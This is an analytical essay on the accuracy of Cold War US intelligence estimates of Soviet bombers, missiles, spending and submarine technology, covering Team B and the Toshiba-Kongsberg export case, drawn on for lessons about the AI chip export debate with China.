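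In May 1957, the board that drafted the National Intelligence Estimates reviewed the evidence in CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957). It put the Soviet force at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, while the last estimate had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by the middle of that year. The board doubted the forecast of 800 heavy bombers but recommended collecting evidence for several more months before revising it. In November 1957, the official forecast for 1960 was still 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers.

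The *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by the president's son, then a White House aide, compares that forecast with its successor. The Army and the Joint Staff had thought the 1957 figures too high, the Navy had preferred the low end of the range, and the Air Force had argued that the figures would cover only bombers, with tankers in addition. By December 1958, the forecast for 1960 had fallen to between 100 and 200 aircraft, including tankers.

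Between the two forecasts, analysts began to rely less on what Soviet leaders might want and more on what Soviet factories were producing. In a 1958 special estimate, they reported that the only plant known to make Bisons, in Moscow, had built about 85. Its output had peaked at three or four a month in the summer of 1957 and then fallen. Even at its peak rate, the plant would have needed more than six years to reach a total of 400.

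### The missile gap

Until early 1957, American analysts expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and in October it launched Sputnik. In a special estimate that December, analysts changed the expected date to between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

The famous figure of 500 missiles comes from the same estimate. The analysts wrote that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after its first ten entered service, and could have 500 after two or at most three years. If the first ten had been ready in mid-1958, the 500 would have followed by mid-1961 at the latest.

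The text describes how fast the Soviet Union could build missiles if it tried, but Garthoff treats it as an estimate of what the Soviet Union would deploy. In August 1958 the analysts added a footnote saying that they had picked the numbers 100 and 500 "arbitrarily" to illustrate Soviet capacity, and were not estimating probable stockpiles. But they had blurred the distinction themselves in December 1957, when they also wrote that the Soviet Union would seek a substantial ICBM force as rapidly as possible, and defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. Garthoff's reading is therefore understandable, though a score of 125 overstates how wrong the analysts' actual expectation was.

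When John Eisenhower summarised the next estimate for the White House, he reported that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in 1962 or possibly 1961, but he did not mention that the number was arbitrary.

There was little evidence for these figures. By August 1958 the analysts knew of four to six test flights of about 3,500 nautical miles, and they admitted they had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce or deploy the missile. Soviet boasts substituted for the missing evidence, such as Khrushchev's claim in November 1959 that a single factory had produced more than 250 ICBMs in a year.

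In February 1960 the analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would probably have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. They based this partly on how many ICBMs they calculated Soviet planners would need to destroy American bases and cities. They warned that the result was especially sensitive to their assumptions about how well the missiles would perform and how American forces would develop.

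The Air Force dissented from part of this estimate. It expected 185 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961, which was inside the agreed range, but 640 by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected 350 to 450 by then. It argued that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not settle for deterrence. The Army and Navy thought the number in mid-1961 would be towards the low end of the agreed range.

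The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cites the missile gap as a case in which officials sidelined correct dissents from the Army and Navy. Those services were closer to the truth over the whole period, but the range they accepted in February 1960 started at 140 missiles, 35 times the real number. Even someone who trusted only the dissenters that month would have believed in a large Soviet missile force.

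The agencies also argued about a long pause in Soviet ICBM tests in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force took the pause to mean that the missile worked and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it. The CIA, Army and Navy thought it meant that engineers had run into problems. Both explanations fitted the evidence, so the agencies could not settle the argument.

The first Soviet ICBM was twice the size of its American counterparts and used fuel that crews could not store on board. The Soviet Union deployed only four launchers for it and waited for a better missile.

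A U-2 might have revealed this in 1960. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down the U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, who was due to photograph a suspected missile base at Plesetsk. According to the CIA history, Plesetsk was the only working ICBM base in the country. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union stopped, and John F. Kennedy, then a Democratic senator, campaigned for president that autumn on the claim that the Republicans had let the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles.

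The first photographic satellites replaced the U-2 over the following winter. By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to have ICBM bases, and had found only five confirmed or possible bases. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had told his handlers that spring that Khrushchev's claims were a bluff. The analysts cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers.

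The Bulletin article, which follows the former Pentagon adviser Daniel Ellsberg, says that the 1961 NIE put the Soviet force at exactly four missiles. Garthoff's account contradicts this, because four is the later count and the September estimate was still somewhat too high. But the broad point stands, because the United States already had about forty ICBMs, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

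### The underestimates

US analysts overestimated the Soviet weapons that could reach America while underestimating those that could reach Europe and Asia. Garthoff writes that they expected the Soviet force of jet medium bombers to level off at about 700, but that by 1960 it was more than twice as large.

The March 1956 estimate was too low, but how far off it was depends on which aircraft are counted. It projected 700 Badgers, the main Soviet medium bomber, in Long Range Aviation, the Soviet strategic bomber force. By mid-1959 that force had about 1,050, which was 50 percent more than projected. Garthoff's "more than twice" is right only if it includes another 410 or so Badgers in the navy and tactical air units.

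A single mistaken belief about Soviet priorities probably explains much of both the overestimate of heavy bombers and the underestimate of medium ones. In March 1956 the analysts expected Long Range Aviation to have 1,400 bombers in mid-1959: 700 Badgers, 400 Bisons and 300 Bears. By the later figures it had about 1,395: 1,050 Badgers, about 120 Bisons and Bears, and 225 older piston-engined bombers. The analysts had assumed that existing units would stay at roughly full strength and receive new aircraft. Their total was almost exactly right, but they were wrong about which aircraft the units would receive.

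The forecasts of medium-range missiles went wrong in a similar way. In 1960 analysts expected the Soviet Union to stop at 250 launchers, the number they thought it needed. As new sites kept appearing, they raised the expected peak to as many as 300 in June 1961, 450 that September and 650 in July 1962. In March 1963, with about 600 launchers finished and 75 under construction, they forecast a peak of 700 to 750, and the force peaked at 709.

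Mirror-imaging probably contributed to these errors, since American planners cared most about weapons that could cross oceans. In a 1963 NIE, published by the State Department, analysts attributed the Soviet concentration on Europe and Asia partly to "an apparent lag in military thinking". But Soviet leaders had good reason to worry about those regions, because American bombers and missiles were stationed there, near Soviet borders.

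From 1963 the analysts underestimated ICBMs as well. They were right about the near future but wrongly expected the build-up to slow down. In 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970. The Air Force's forecast was again the highest, at 600 to 900. Garthoff gives the real number as 1,371. That figure comes from an estimate dated November 1970, so the mid-1970 number may have been somewhat lower, but the forecast was still clearly too low.

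The problem was again that analysts had to guess what Soviet leaders wanted. In a November 1961 estimate, which Garthoff later selected for publication, they considered whether the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles to destroy American nuclear forces before they could launch, only enough to destroy cities, or something in between. In the late 1950s the analysts had leaned towards the larger ambitions. By 1965 they explicitly assumed that Soviet leaders wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", so they projected a force that would level off.

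Satellites photographed launch sites that existed or were under construction. These photographs could show what the Soviet Union would have in a year or two, but not what its leaders would decide to build after that.

In a 1974 article in *Foreign Policy*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused American officials of consistently underestimating Soviet forces. He compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that most forecasts had been too low. The declassified NIEs largely support him on ICBMs. But his comparison left out the largest overestimates, because it began just after the missile gap was found not to exist. His accusation nonetheless helped bring about the Team B exercise of 1976, in which outside critics wrote a rival estimate.

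### Are threats always inflated?

Of the ten forecasts in the table, five were too high, four were too low and one was right, so the record doesn't support the claim that warnings of foreign threats are always too high. These are well-known cases and not a random sample, so they can't show how often analysts err in each direction. A critic could find inflation by choosing 1955 to 1961, or complacency by choosing 1963 to 1969. The popular lesson of the missile gap is that governments exaggerate foreign threats. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article applies a careful version of that lesson to AI, and its advice that policymakers treat warnings of an "AI gap" with China sceptically is reasonable.

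CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* concludes that analysts underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as many as they had overestimated them in the 1950s, but that the later error was a far smaller share of the Soviet force. The earlier overestimates look much worse as ratios partly because the Soviet Union had so few ICBMs in 1961 that almost any forecast would have been many times too high.

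The Air Force's record is the best evidence that interests affected the estimates. It gave the highest ICBM forecasts in both 1960 and 1964. Its 1960 forecast was the least accurate of any agency's, while its 1964 forecast was the most accurate, though still too low. An agency's interests can therefore help predict whether its estimate will be higher than other agencies' estimates, but not whether it will be higher than the true number. If Nvidia says that the PLA barely uses its chips and a congressional commission says that the PLA depends on them, their interests explain why they disagree, but the truth need not lie halfway between their claims.

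Some errors in both directions came from estimates that did not change. Throughout the early and middle 1950s, American analysts put the Soviet armed forces at between 4 and 4.5 million people. According to Garthoff, the real number rose from under 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then fell to around 4 million by the late 1950s. The estimate was therefore far too low in 1952–53 and somewhat too high by the end of the period, a shift that did not require analysts to become more alarmist.

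New observations generally did more than argument to correct the estimates, and this error is the main exception. After Khrushchev announced a figure of 3.6 million in January 1960, the CIA made the military services justify their higher numbers unit by unit. They often could not, and by May all the agencies had accepted that Khrushchev was substantially correct. Argument worked because the services had to show the evidence behind each part of the total. Argument had not settled the dispute over the pause in missile tests, because neither side had evidence that could rule out the other's explanation.

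Forecasts were also less accurate further into the future. In an NIE of December 1960, the analysts admitted that the certainty of their five-year estimates "falls off markedly for the later years". Their October 1963 estimate was accurate for the next two years but too low for 1969. In 1970 the analysts widened the range, offering several possible futures with between 1,350 and 2,100 ICBMs. The real number fell inside that range, but Garthoff considers the range too broad to have been very useful.

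Some later forecasts can't be scored fairly because policy changed the outcome. In the late 1960s, analysts warned that the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for shooting down incoming missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union then signed a treaty in 1972, tightened in 1974, that limited each side to 100. Nobody knows how many the Soviet Union would have built otherwise. Another agreement stopped the growth of the Soviet ICBM force. Without it, the forecasts for 1975 might have been even further below the actual number.

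### Two misses of another kind

Bombers and missile bases are large, and analysts could eventually count them. They did worse with programmes that left little to see.

In the summer of 1949, American intelligence officials thought the Soviet Union could not test an atomic bomb before mid-1950 and would most probably do so in mid-1953. It tested one on 29 August 1949. The Americans found out a few days later, when an Air Force plane collected radioactive debris over the North Pacific.

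After that they overestimated the Soviet stockpile. In April 1950 NSC 68, the policy paper that made the case for American rearmament, used a forecast of 200 Soviet bombs by mid-1954 to mark that year as a time of special danger. Garthoff calls the forecast somewhat inflated. In August 1950 CIA analysts credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs that it could use against the United States, but Garthoff says it had no stockpile of ready weapons in 1950. The surprise of 1949 may have encouraged these overestimates, much as Sputnik later encouraged overestimates of Soviet missiles.

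The second miss lasted much longer. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medicines. Biopreparat in fact ran a large part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, with tens of thousands of employees and research on diseases that included anthrax and plague.

In the March 1956 NIE, American analysts already reported evidence of Soviet research on anthrax and plague as weapons. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and American officials suspected an accident with a weapon. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The size of the programme and Biopreparat's part in it became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its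 institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

Satellites failed to expose Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much the same from above as one that grows them for weapons. It took a witness from inside the programme to establish what the buildings were for. Civilian and military data centres are similarly hard to tell apart from above. Biopreparat shows that a civilian label can hide a large military programme for more than a decade, but it is not evidence that China is hiding one.

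## The Team B exercise and the estimates of 1974 to 1986

By the mid-1970s, American analysts had underestimated the growth of Soviet long-range missile forces for most of a decade, and critics such as Wohlstetter accused them of doing so habitually. In 1976 the CIA tried to correct this with competitive analysis, in which separate teams study the same evidence and defend their own conclusions. The best-known team of outsiders, Team B, made several forecasts specific enough to check against later evidence.

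### How the exercise worked

*The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, traces the Team B exercise to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders who reviewed intelligence work for the president. The board thought that the National Intelligence Estimates understated Soviet progress in strategic weapons, and in August 1975 its chairman, George Anderson, proposed the exercise to President Gerald Ford. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off by suggesting that it first examine an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. George Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed.

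The exercise had three outside teams. Two studied the technical questions of missile accuracy and air defences. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its members and advisers included retired generals, former ambassadors and Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence.

The team was open about its slant in the introduction to its report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), writing that its members had been "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. They were asked to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates indicated and, if so, to explain what was wrong with the estimates. But a clever team can make a good case for many false claims,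 so even an excellent answer would not have shown Bush what was most likely true. The members also had only twelve weeks, which they called insufficient.

Accounts differ on who chose Team B's members. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that members of the advisory board took an active part in the selection. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, insists that he picked the whole team himself, with Bush's approval, and had not met anyone on the board before he joined.

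The outsiders and the official analysts worked mostly apart and met formally three times to argue over their drafts. The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to face Team B's generals and ambassadors. The committee found that the two sides had useful exchanges on the technical questions but few on Soviet objectives. Details leaked to the press, most prominently in a *New York Times* article of 26 December 1976, less than a month before Jimmy Carter became president. The committee could not establish who had leaked them. It rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees".

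### Scoring Team B's forecasts

Team B concluded that the official estimates had consistently understated Soviet strategic programmes. In its view Soviet leaders wanted superiority over the United States and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that the threat might peak between about 1980 and 1983.

Team B's clearest forecast concerned the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. Analysts disagreed about whether the Soviet Union intended it only for targets in Europe and Asia or also for attacks on the United States. Team B expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984". Garthoff gives the actual number as 235, so the forecast was 2.1 times the actual number. The team also used its forecast as evidence of Soviet intentions, arguing that so many Backfires, together with a smaller new bomber called the Fencer, would be more than the Soviet Union needed for nearby targets.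 That argument is much weaker with half as many Backfires.

Team B acknowledged that the Soviet air force had few tankers and had practised refuelling very little. But it argued that every Backfire seen so far had equipment for refuelling in the air, and that the United States counted its own FB-111 as a strategic bomber even though it had a shorter range than the Backfire. Team B was inferring Soviet plans from American practice, which is the mirror-imaging it blamed for the CIA's worst errors.

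Team B said that the official estimates of Soviet missile accuracy had been too low, and Garthoff agrees that they tended to be in the early 1970s. But he finds that Team B overestimated the accuracy of two new Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. The official analysts made the same mistake from 1977 to 1980. Garthoff attributes their error to better-than-expected Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978, not to Team B's arguments.

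Team B also criticised the draft official estimate for predicting that the SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile, would remain a small programme, but the Soviet Union never deployed the missile.

Garthoff is less fair to the team on missile defence. He writes that Team B estimated that the Soviet Union would field a mobile missile defence system, which it never did. The team wrote only that mobile components, combined with existing anti-aircraft missiles, "could produce a significant ABM [anti-ballistic missile] capability". Nobody can judge that claim by what happened, because it is consistent with the Soviet Union never fielding such a system. This vagueness is itself a fault, because readers can easily take the sentence as a forecast, as Garthoff did.

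### When finding nothing counts as evidence

American missile submarines were the hardest part of the nuclear force for the Soviet Union to attack, because it could not find them in the open ocean. In 1975 the official analysts judged that it had little chance of solving this problem within ten years. Team B disagreed. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on detecting submarines without using sound, and Team B wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one without the Americans noticing.

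A simpler explanation was that the research had failed. To outsiders, failed research usually looks like heavy spending with no results. According to Garthoff, the threat never arose.

A small calculation shows what is wrong with the team's step. Suppose that analysts start by giving a 10% chance that the system exists. If it exists, they have a 60% chance of having seen some sign of it by now. If it doesn't, they have a 5% chance of having seen something that misleads them. They have seen nothing. The chance that the system exists is then

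(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 4.5%

Finding nothing has cut the probability by more than half. If the Soviet Union could hide the system so well that analysts were equally likely to find nothing whether or not it existed, the probability would stay at 10%. It would rise only if analysts were more likely to find nothing when the system existed than when it didn't. That can happen, for instance, when a government suddenly stops publishing research it used to discuss openly, but Team B gave no evidence of that kind.

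The team's reasoning also made its claim impossible to test, because a sighting of the system would have confirmed the threat, and the team took the lack of one to suggest that the threat was hidden. The team's fallback position was that the probability of Soviet success was "not zero", which is true of almost anything.

Team B reasonably objected that a firm ten-year forecast was too confident when American scientists understood some of the technology poorly, and it asked for a thorough review by neutral experts. When analysts know little about a technology, they should widen their estimate in both directions rather than shift it towards danger.

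An analyst should learn more from finding nothing when the search was likely to succeed. A satellite had little chance of revealing what went on inside Biopreparat's buildings, so the lack of proof was only weak reassurance. In the chip debate, an official who suspects that the PLA is hiding an AI programme could avoid Team B's mistake by saying in advance what signs the programme should leave and by what date. An official who treats PLA tenders for Nvidia chips as proof of demand, and then treats their disappearance as proof of secrecy, is no longer testing the claim.

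### The official estimates were too high as well

Team B attacked the official analysts for complacency, but the analysts were already overestimating an important measure, the speed at which the Soviet Union would replace old missiles, bombers and submarines with new ones. In April 1989 the CIA completed a review of its own record, *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*, whose summary Garthoff has republished. The reviewers found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overstated this speed, even in the projections that assumed a low level of Soviet effort.

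In 1975, for example, analysts expected the Soviet Union to replace over 90% of its long-range missiles and bombers by 1985, but it replaced less than 60%. In 1985 they expected it to replace almost all of its ICBMs within ten years, but more than a third of the way through that period it had replaced about 10%. A new heavy bomber that they had expected in 1978 arrived in 1988.

The reviewers also checked the predicted dates of first deployment for 17 weapon systems since 1970. Analysts had predicted six dates accurately, ten too early and one too late. If early and late errors were equally likely and the forecasts were independent, at least ten of the eleven errors would be early only about 0.6% of the time. The forecasts were not really independent, because the same agencies made them using similar assumptions, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

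That pattern doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated on purpose. The reviewers blamed it on a misunderstanding of what the Soviet military wanted, Soviet decisions to slow some programmes to comply with arms control limits, and technical problems. Analysts had also used the rapid missile build-up of the late 1960s as a guide to later rates, but the Soviet Union never came close to that pace again. A forecaster who assumes that a rival's engineers will keep to schedule will usually predict progress too early, even with no motive to exaggerate.

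From 1970 to 1977 the actual number of Soviet warheads fell within the range of the official estimates, but in the middle of the decade this was only because two errors happened to cancel out. Analysts had expected the Soviets to replace missiles faster than they did, and had credited each new submarine missile with only about half as many warheads as it turned out to carry. From 1978 to 1985, Garthoff reports, even the low end of the official range was above the real number.

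The reviewers recommended comparing each new forecast with all the forecasts of the previous ten years. Comparing it only with last year's can hide a steady error, because each small correction looks reasonable.

### The window of vulnerability and the spending gap

Two of these overestimates became public alarms. In the 1970s the United States kept 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. A Soviet warhead had to land very close to a silo to destroy it, so the danger depended heavily on accuracy. American officials feared a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of the Minuteman force. The expected date kept moving:

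| Year of estimate | When analysts expected a serious threat to Minuteman |
|---|---|
| 1973 | by 1982 |
| 1974 | 1981–85 |
| 1978 | 1980–81 |
| 1984–85 | early 1990s |

In 1978 analysts moved the projected date of the danger earlier because they had raised their estimates of Soviet missile accuracy. By early 1984 they had concluded that those estimates were too high, and they soon postponed the projected date by a decade.

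Even an accurate estimate of the threat to Minuteman would not have shown that the United States was in danger of defeat, because it also had bombers and missile submarines. The official analysts pointed out in 1973 that these would still deter an attack, and a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft made the same point in 1983. In 1980 the United States had about 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. People who spoke of a window of vulnerability were treating a threat to one weapon as a threat to the whole force. It would be a similar mistake in the chip debate to conclude that the military balance would shift from evidence that the PLA would do one task better.

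The other alarm was about Soviet defence spending. From 1976 to 1983 officials said it was growing by 4–5% a year, and both the Carter and Reagan administrations used the figure to argue for larger American defence budgets. In 1982 CIA analysts found that growth since 1976 had averaged only about 2%, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. Growth of 4–5% a year raises a budget by 27–34% over six years, compared with about 13% at 2%.

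The CIA gave Congress the new figures in 1983. According to Garthoff, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and other officials stopped mentioning the subject. This is better evidence of threat inflation than the original mistake, which may have been honest, because officials had publicised the alarming number but not its correction.

Team B's record on spending is mixed. It said that the CIA had long underestimated Soviet defence spending, which the CIA had just accepted. New evidence, including testimony from someone who had seen the Soviet budget, suggested that the figure for 1970 was twice the American estimate. But Team B also asserted that competition from the civilian economy had not restrained Soviet strategic forces and was unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. Its correct criticism of the CIA's estimates had encouraged this forecast, which was wrong because the slowdown in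 spending had begun at almost exactly that time.

### The case for Team B

Pipes defended Team B by arguing that official analysts misread Soviet purposes because they judged Soviet forces by an American doctrine that Soviet leaders had never accepted. In his account, scientists had dominated American nuclear strategy since the late 1950s and believed that nuclear weapons were too destructive to have any rational use except deterrence. This belief led to the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because each could destroy the other even after being struck first. Pipes thought the scientists mistook this conclusion for a law of nature and paid too little attention to Russian history and Soviet military writing.

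Team B's report makes the argument more carefully. Satellites show what weapons a country has, but not why it wants them. Analysts who avoid the question of purpose still have to interpret the photographs, so they rely on unstated assumptions, which tend to come from their own country. Team B thought this was why the estimates of the 1960s had been too low. It pointed to evidence that seemed to fit a different purpose from the one analysts had assumed, including Soviet writing about winning a nuclear war, a large civil defence programme and more than 700 command posts and other facilities built to survive a nuclear attack.

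Much of this criticism was sound. The analysts of the mid-1960s had assumed that the Soviet Union would settle for a modest deterrent. In February 1976, months before Team B began work, a study of the official record, which Garthoff also republished, found that those estimates had not conveyed how determined the Soviet Union was to build large forces and prepare to fight with them. By 1981 the CIA itself was describing a Soviet doctrine that called for forces able "to fight and win future conflicts".

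A doctrine for winning a war is weak evidence that leaders expect to win one, because armies routinely plan for victory. In its estimate for 1979, the CIA calculated that an American attack would immediately kill about 15 million Soviet people even with the cities evacuated and the shelters full, and about 85 million with little preparation. Team B also thought that insecurity played a much smaller part in Soviet thinking than Americans supposed. But during the years when Team B had expected Soviet confidence to be most dangerous, Soviet intelligence was on an unparalleled alert for a surprise nuclear attack by the West. The alert began in 1981, and the alarm peaked in late 1983.

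Garthoff says the dispute about Soviet intentions still cannot be fully resolved, although no evidence has appeared that Soviet leaders ever thought they could win a nuclear war. Team B's broadest claim is therefore harder to check than its count of bombers.

Some analysts still defend the exercise. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, republished parts of the report in 2025 with a short introduction. NIPP's *Intelligence Report of Team B* credits the team with identifying mirror-imaging, political pressure, rivalry between agencies and the habit of studying each weapon in isolation, and says some of these problems still distort American assessments of adversaries. That may well be true, but the introduction gives no current example.

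The introduction is less convincing about the 1970s. It describes the official estimates of the time as divorced from reality but does not mention that they overstated the pace of modernisation. NIPP's excerpt also omits Team B's main warning about itself, the sentence in which its members disclosed that they had been chosen for their sombre views. It keeps the next sentence, in which they said they had tried to be objective.

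### Choosing a team for its views

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of asking outsiders to review the estimates but found that the choice of Team B's members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. It recommended that future panels represent a broad range of opinion. It deliberately did not judge whether Team B or the official analysts were right. Writing after the Cold War, Garthoff concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong and that its specific corrections had always made the threat look larger.

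Garthoff's verdict on Team B is somewhat too harsh. He passes over its sound criticism of the 1960s estimates and overstates its claim about mobile missile defences. But his harsher judgement of its forecasts holds up. Its count of Backfires was far too high, the SS-16 never appeared, and the CIA's 1989 review found errors in the opposite direction from the one Team B had warned about.

Two senators on the committee defended the way the team was chosen. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that if the purpose was to find out why the estimates had been too low, it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with them. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used experts who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop added that judging the quality of an estimate requires asking whether it is accurate. Pipes similarly complained that his critics attacked the team's motives and never asked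 whether its conclusion was true.

All three had a point. A biased person can be right, and a panel balanced to include every opinion may only reproduce the consensus it was supposed to question. But a team of pessimists will probably reach a pessimistic conclusion whether the threat is large or small, so its conclusion is almost no evidence of the threat's size. The team can still supply useful arguments and specific forecasts that other people can check. The same would be true of a panel of chip company executives asked to argue that the PLA hardly needs American chips.

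Bush could have learned more by also appointing a team that thought the official estimates were too high. In 1976 such a team might have noticed that analysts were overestimating how quickly Soviet modernisation would proceed. Nobody asked for one, because the advisory board had already decided that the estimates were too low.

The exercise cannot show whether competitive analysis works in general. Team B differed from the official analysts in its opinions, seniority, instructions and deadline, and the leaks then turned the review into a political fight. With only one such exercise, nobody can tell which of these caused the harm. The technical teams don't settle the question either. The committee praised their discussions in 1978, but it was judging how the teams had worked, and the official estimates of missile accuracy were too high at the time. Isolating the effect of an opposing team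 requires many controlled trials, which psychologists have attempted in experiments on devil's advocacy.

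## Past claims about machine tools and computers sold to rivals

Unlike a heavy bomber, a milling machine or a computer is useful to a power company as well as a navy. For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of such dual-use goods to Communist countries. When some got through, American officials made claims about what the goods had done for Soviet forces. Those claims are the closest precedent for the chip debate because checking them requires evidence on all four links, not just a count of weapons.

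### CoCom and the Bucy report

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris until 1994 and came to include Japan and most of NATO. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty. The members kept three unpublished lists, covering atomic energy, munitions and dual-use industrial goods. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union. But each government enforced the rules itself, and CoCom could not punish a government that ignored them.

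In practice the members often consented to exceptions. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study of CoCom in the *Texas National Security Review*, reports that they granted thousands a year in the 1970s, when relations with the Soviet Union were warmer. For example, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. The machines probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance.

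In 1976 a Defense Department task force under Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, argued that export controls were aimed at the wrong things. The Bucy report put know-how ahead of finished products, because a country that learns to make computers can have as many as it likes. According to Wrubel, it recommended concentrating controls on detailed design and manufacturing instructions, on "keystone" equipment for manufacturing and testing, and on products that came with sophisticated information about how to use them.

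The reasoning was sound, but it widened the controls. Officials can often tell a civilian truck buyer from a military one, but knowing how to make a good engine is useful to both. The Pentagon's new list of critical technologies grew to 800 pages, and Wrubel notes that not everything on it was militarily significant. The Bucy report even argued for controlling computers in ordinary commercial use, because they would improve the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. That claim is hard to disprove, because nearly anything an engineer uses could improve a country's preparedness and nobody can measure by how much.

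The chip controls have widened too. In December 2024 the Biden administration extended them to the fast memory that sits beside AI chips and to 24 more types of chipmaking equipment. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes a former official from that administration as saying, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard". Some of the additions closed real loopholes, so widening the controls doesn't prove that the threat was inflated. But each addition needs its own evidence on use and effect, and officials can easily reuse the evidence they gathered for the first one.

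### Eight milling machines for Leningrad

The most famous breach of CoCom's rules involved the kind of keystone equipment that the Bucy report described. In 1979 Soviet trade officials asked a small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines, which cut metal into precise shapes. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell four for about $17 million. Wicken (1988), in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a Norwegian study of the affair, describes machines two storeys high that could move along nine axes at once and shape ship propellers up to 11 metres across. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that guided them.

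CoCom allowed only two axes, so both companies told their governments that the equipment had two. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four smaller five-axis machines, which it disguised as drilling machines, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Customs officers in Norway and Japan could not inspect the goods and relied on the companies' paperwork. Wako Koeki dismissed its Moscow representative, Kumagai, who then exposed the scheme in a letter to CoCom in December 1985.

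The story became public in 1987. American defence officials said the machines had let the Soviet Union make quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to find by sonar. The Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from Toshiba for up to five years.

The Soviet Union undoubtedly obtained the machines, and few claims about Chinese chip purchases are as well supported. Toshiba Machine admitted the sale, and a Tokyo court convicted the company and two executives in 1988. The convictions covered only later shipments of parts and software, because the time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed.

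It is less clear how the Soviet Union used the machines. Kumagai said that two of the four large machines went to the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad, which built only surface ships, and believed that the other two went to a nearby yard that built submarines. King's College London places all four at the Baltic works. Wrubel reports that American officials first thought the nine-axis machines made submarine propellers, but later believed that the five-axis machines did this and that the nine-axis machines were for aircraft carriers. The machines' location doesn't show which kind of ship they were used for, since one yard can make propellers for another.

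### Did the submarines become quieter first?

If Soviet submarines were already quiet when the machines started work, the machines can't have been the original cause. The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 1960s | Soviet submarines begin to get steadily quieter, by Norwegian accounts |
| 1978 | The Victor III attack submarine enters service and proves quieter than the US Navy expected |
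| April 1981 | Kongsberg signs its contract |
| December 1983 | Two of the nine-axis machines are in place |
| Mid-1984 | By this date the Soviet Union has launched the first Sierra and Akula submarines, which are quieter still |
| Autumn 1984 | The nine-axis machines are fully tested and ready for use |

If these dates are right, the submarines began getting quieter years before the machines arrived. Norman Polmar, a naval analyst interviewed in 1987 for The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*, thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had affected the Sierra and Akula. The autumn 1984 date comes from Kumagai, who had accompanied Toshiba's technicians as an interpreter. He had fallen out with the companies and had reason to make them look bad, so his date is more credible because it helps their defence.

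Polmar's argument isn't conclusive, because a navy can fit a new propeller to a submarine after launching it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, an unnamed American official insisted that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". But the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that by the time of the Tokyo verdict, American authorities had contradicted one another about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale.

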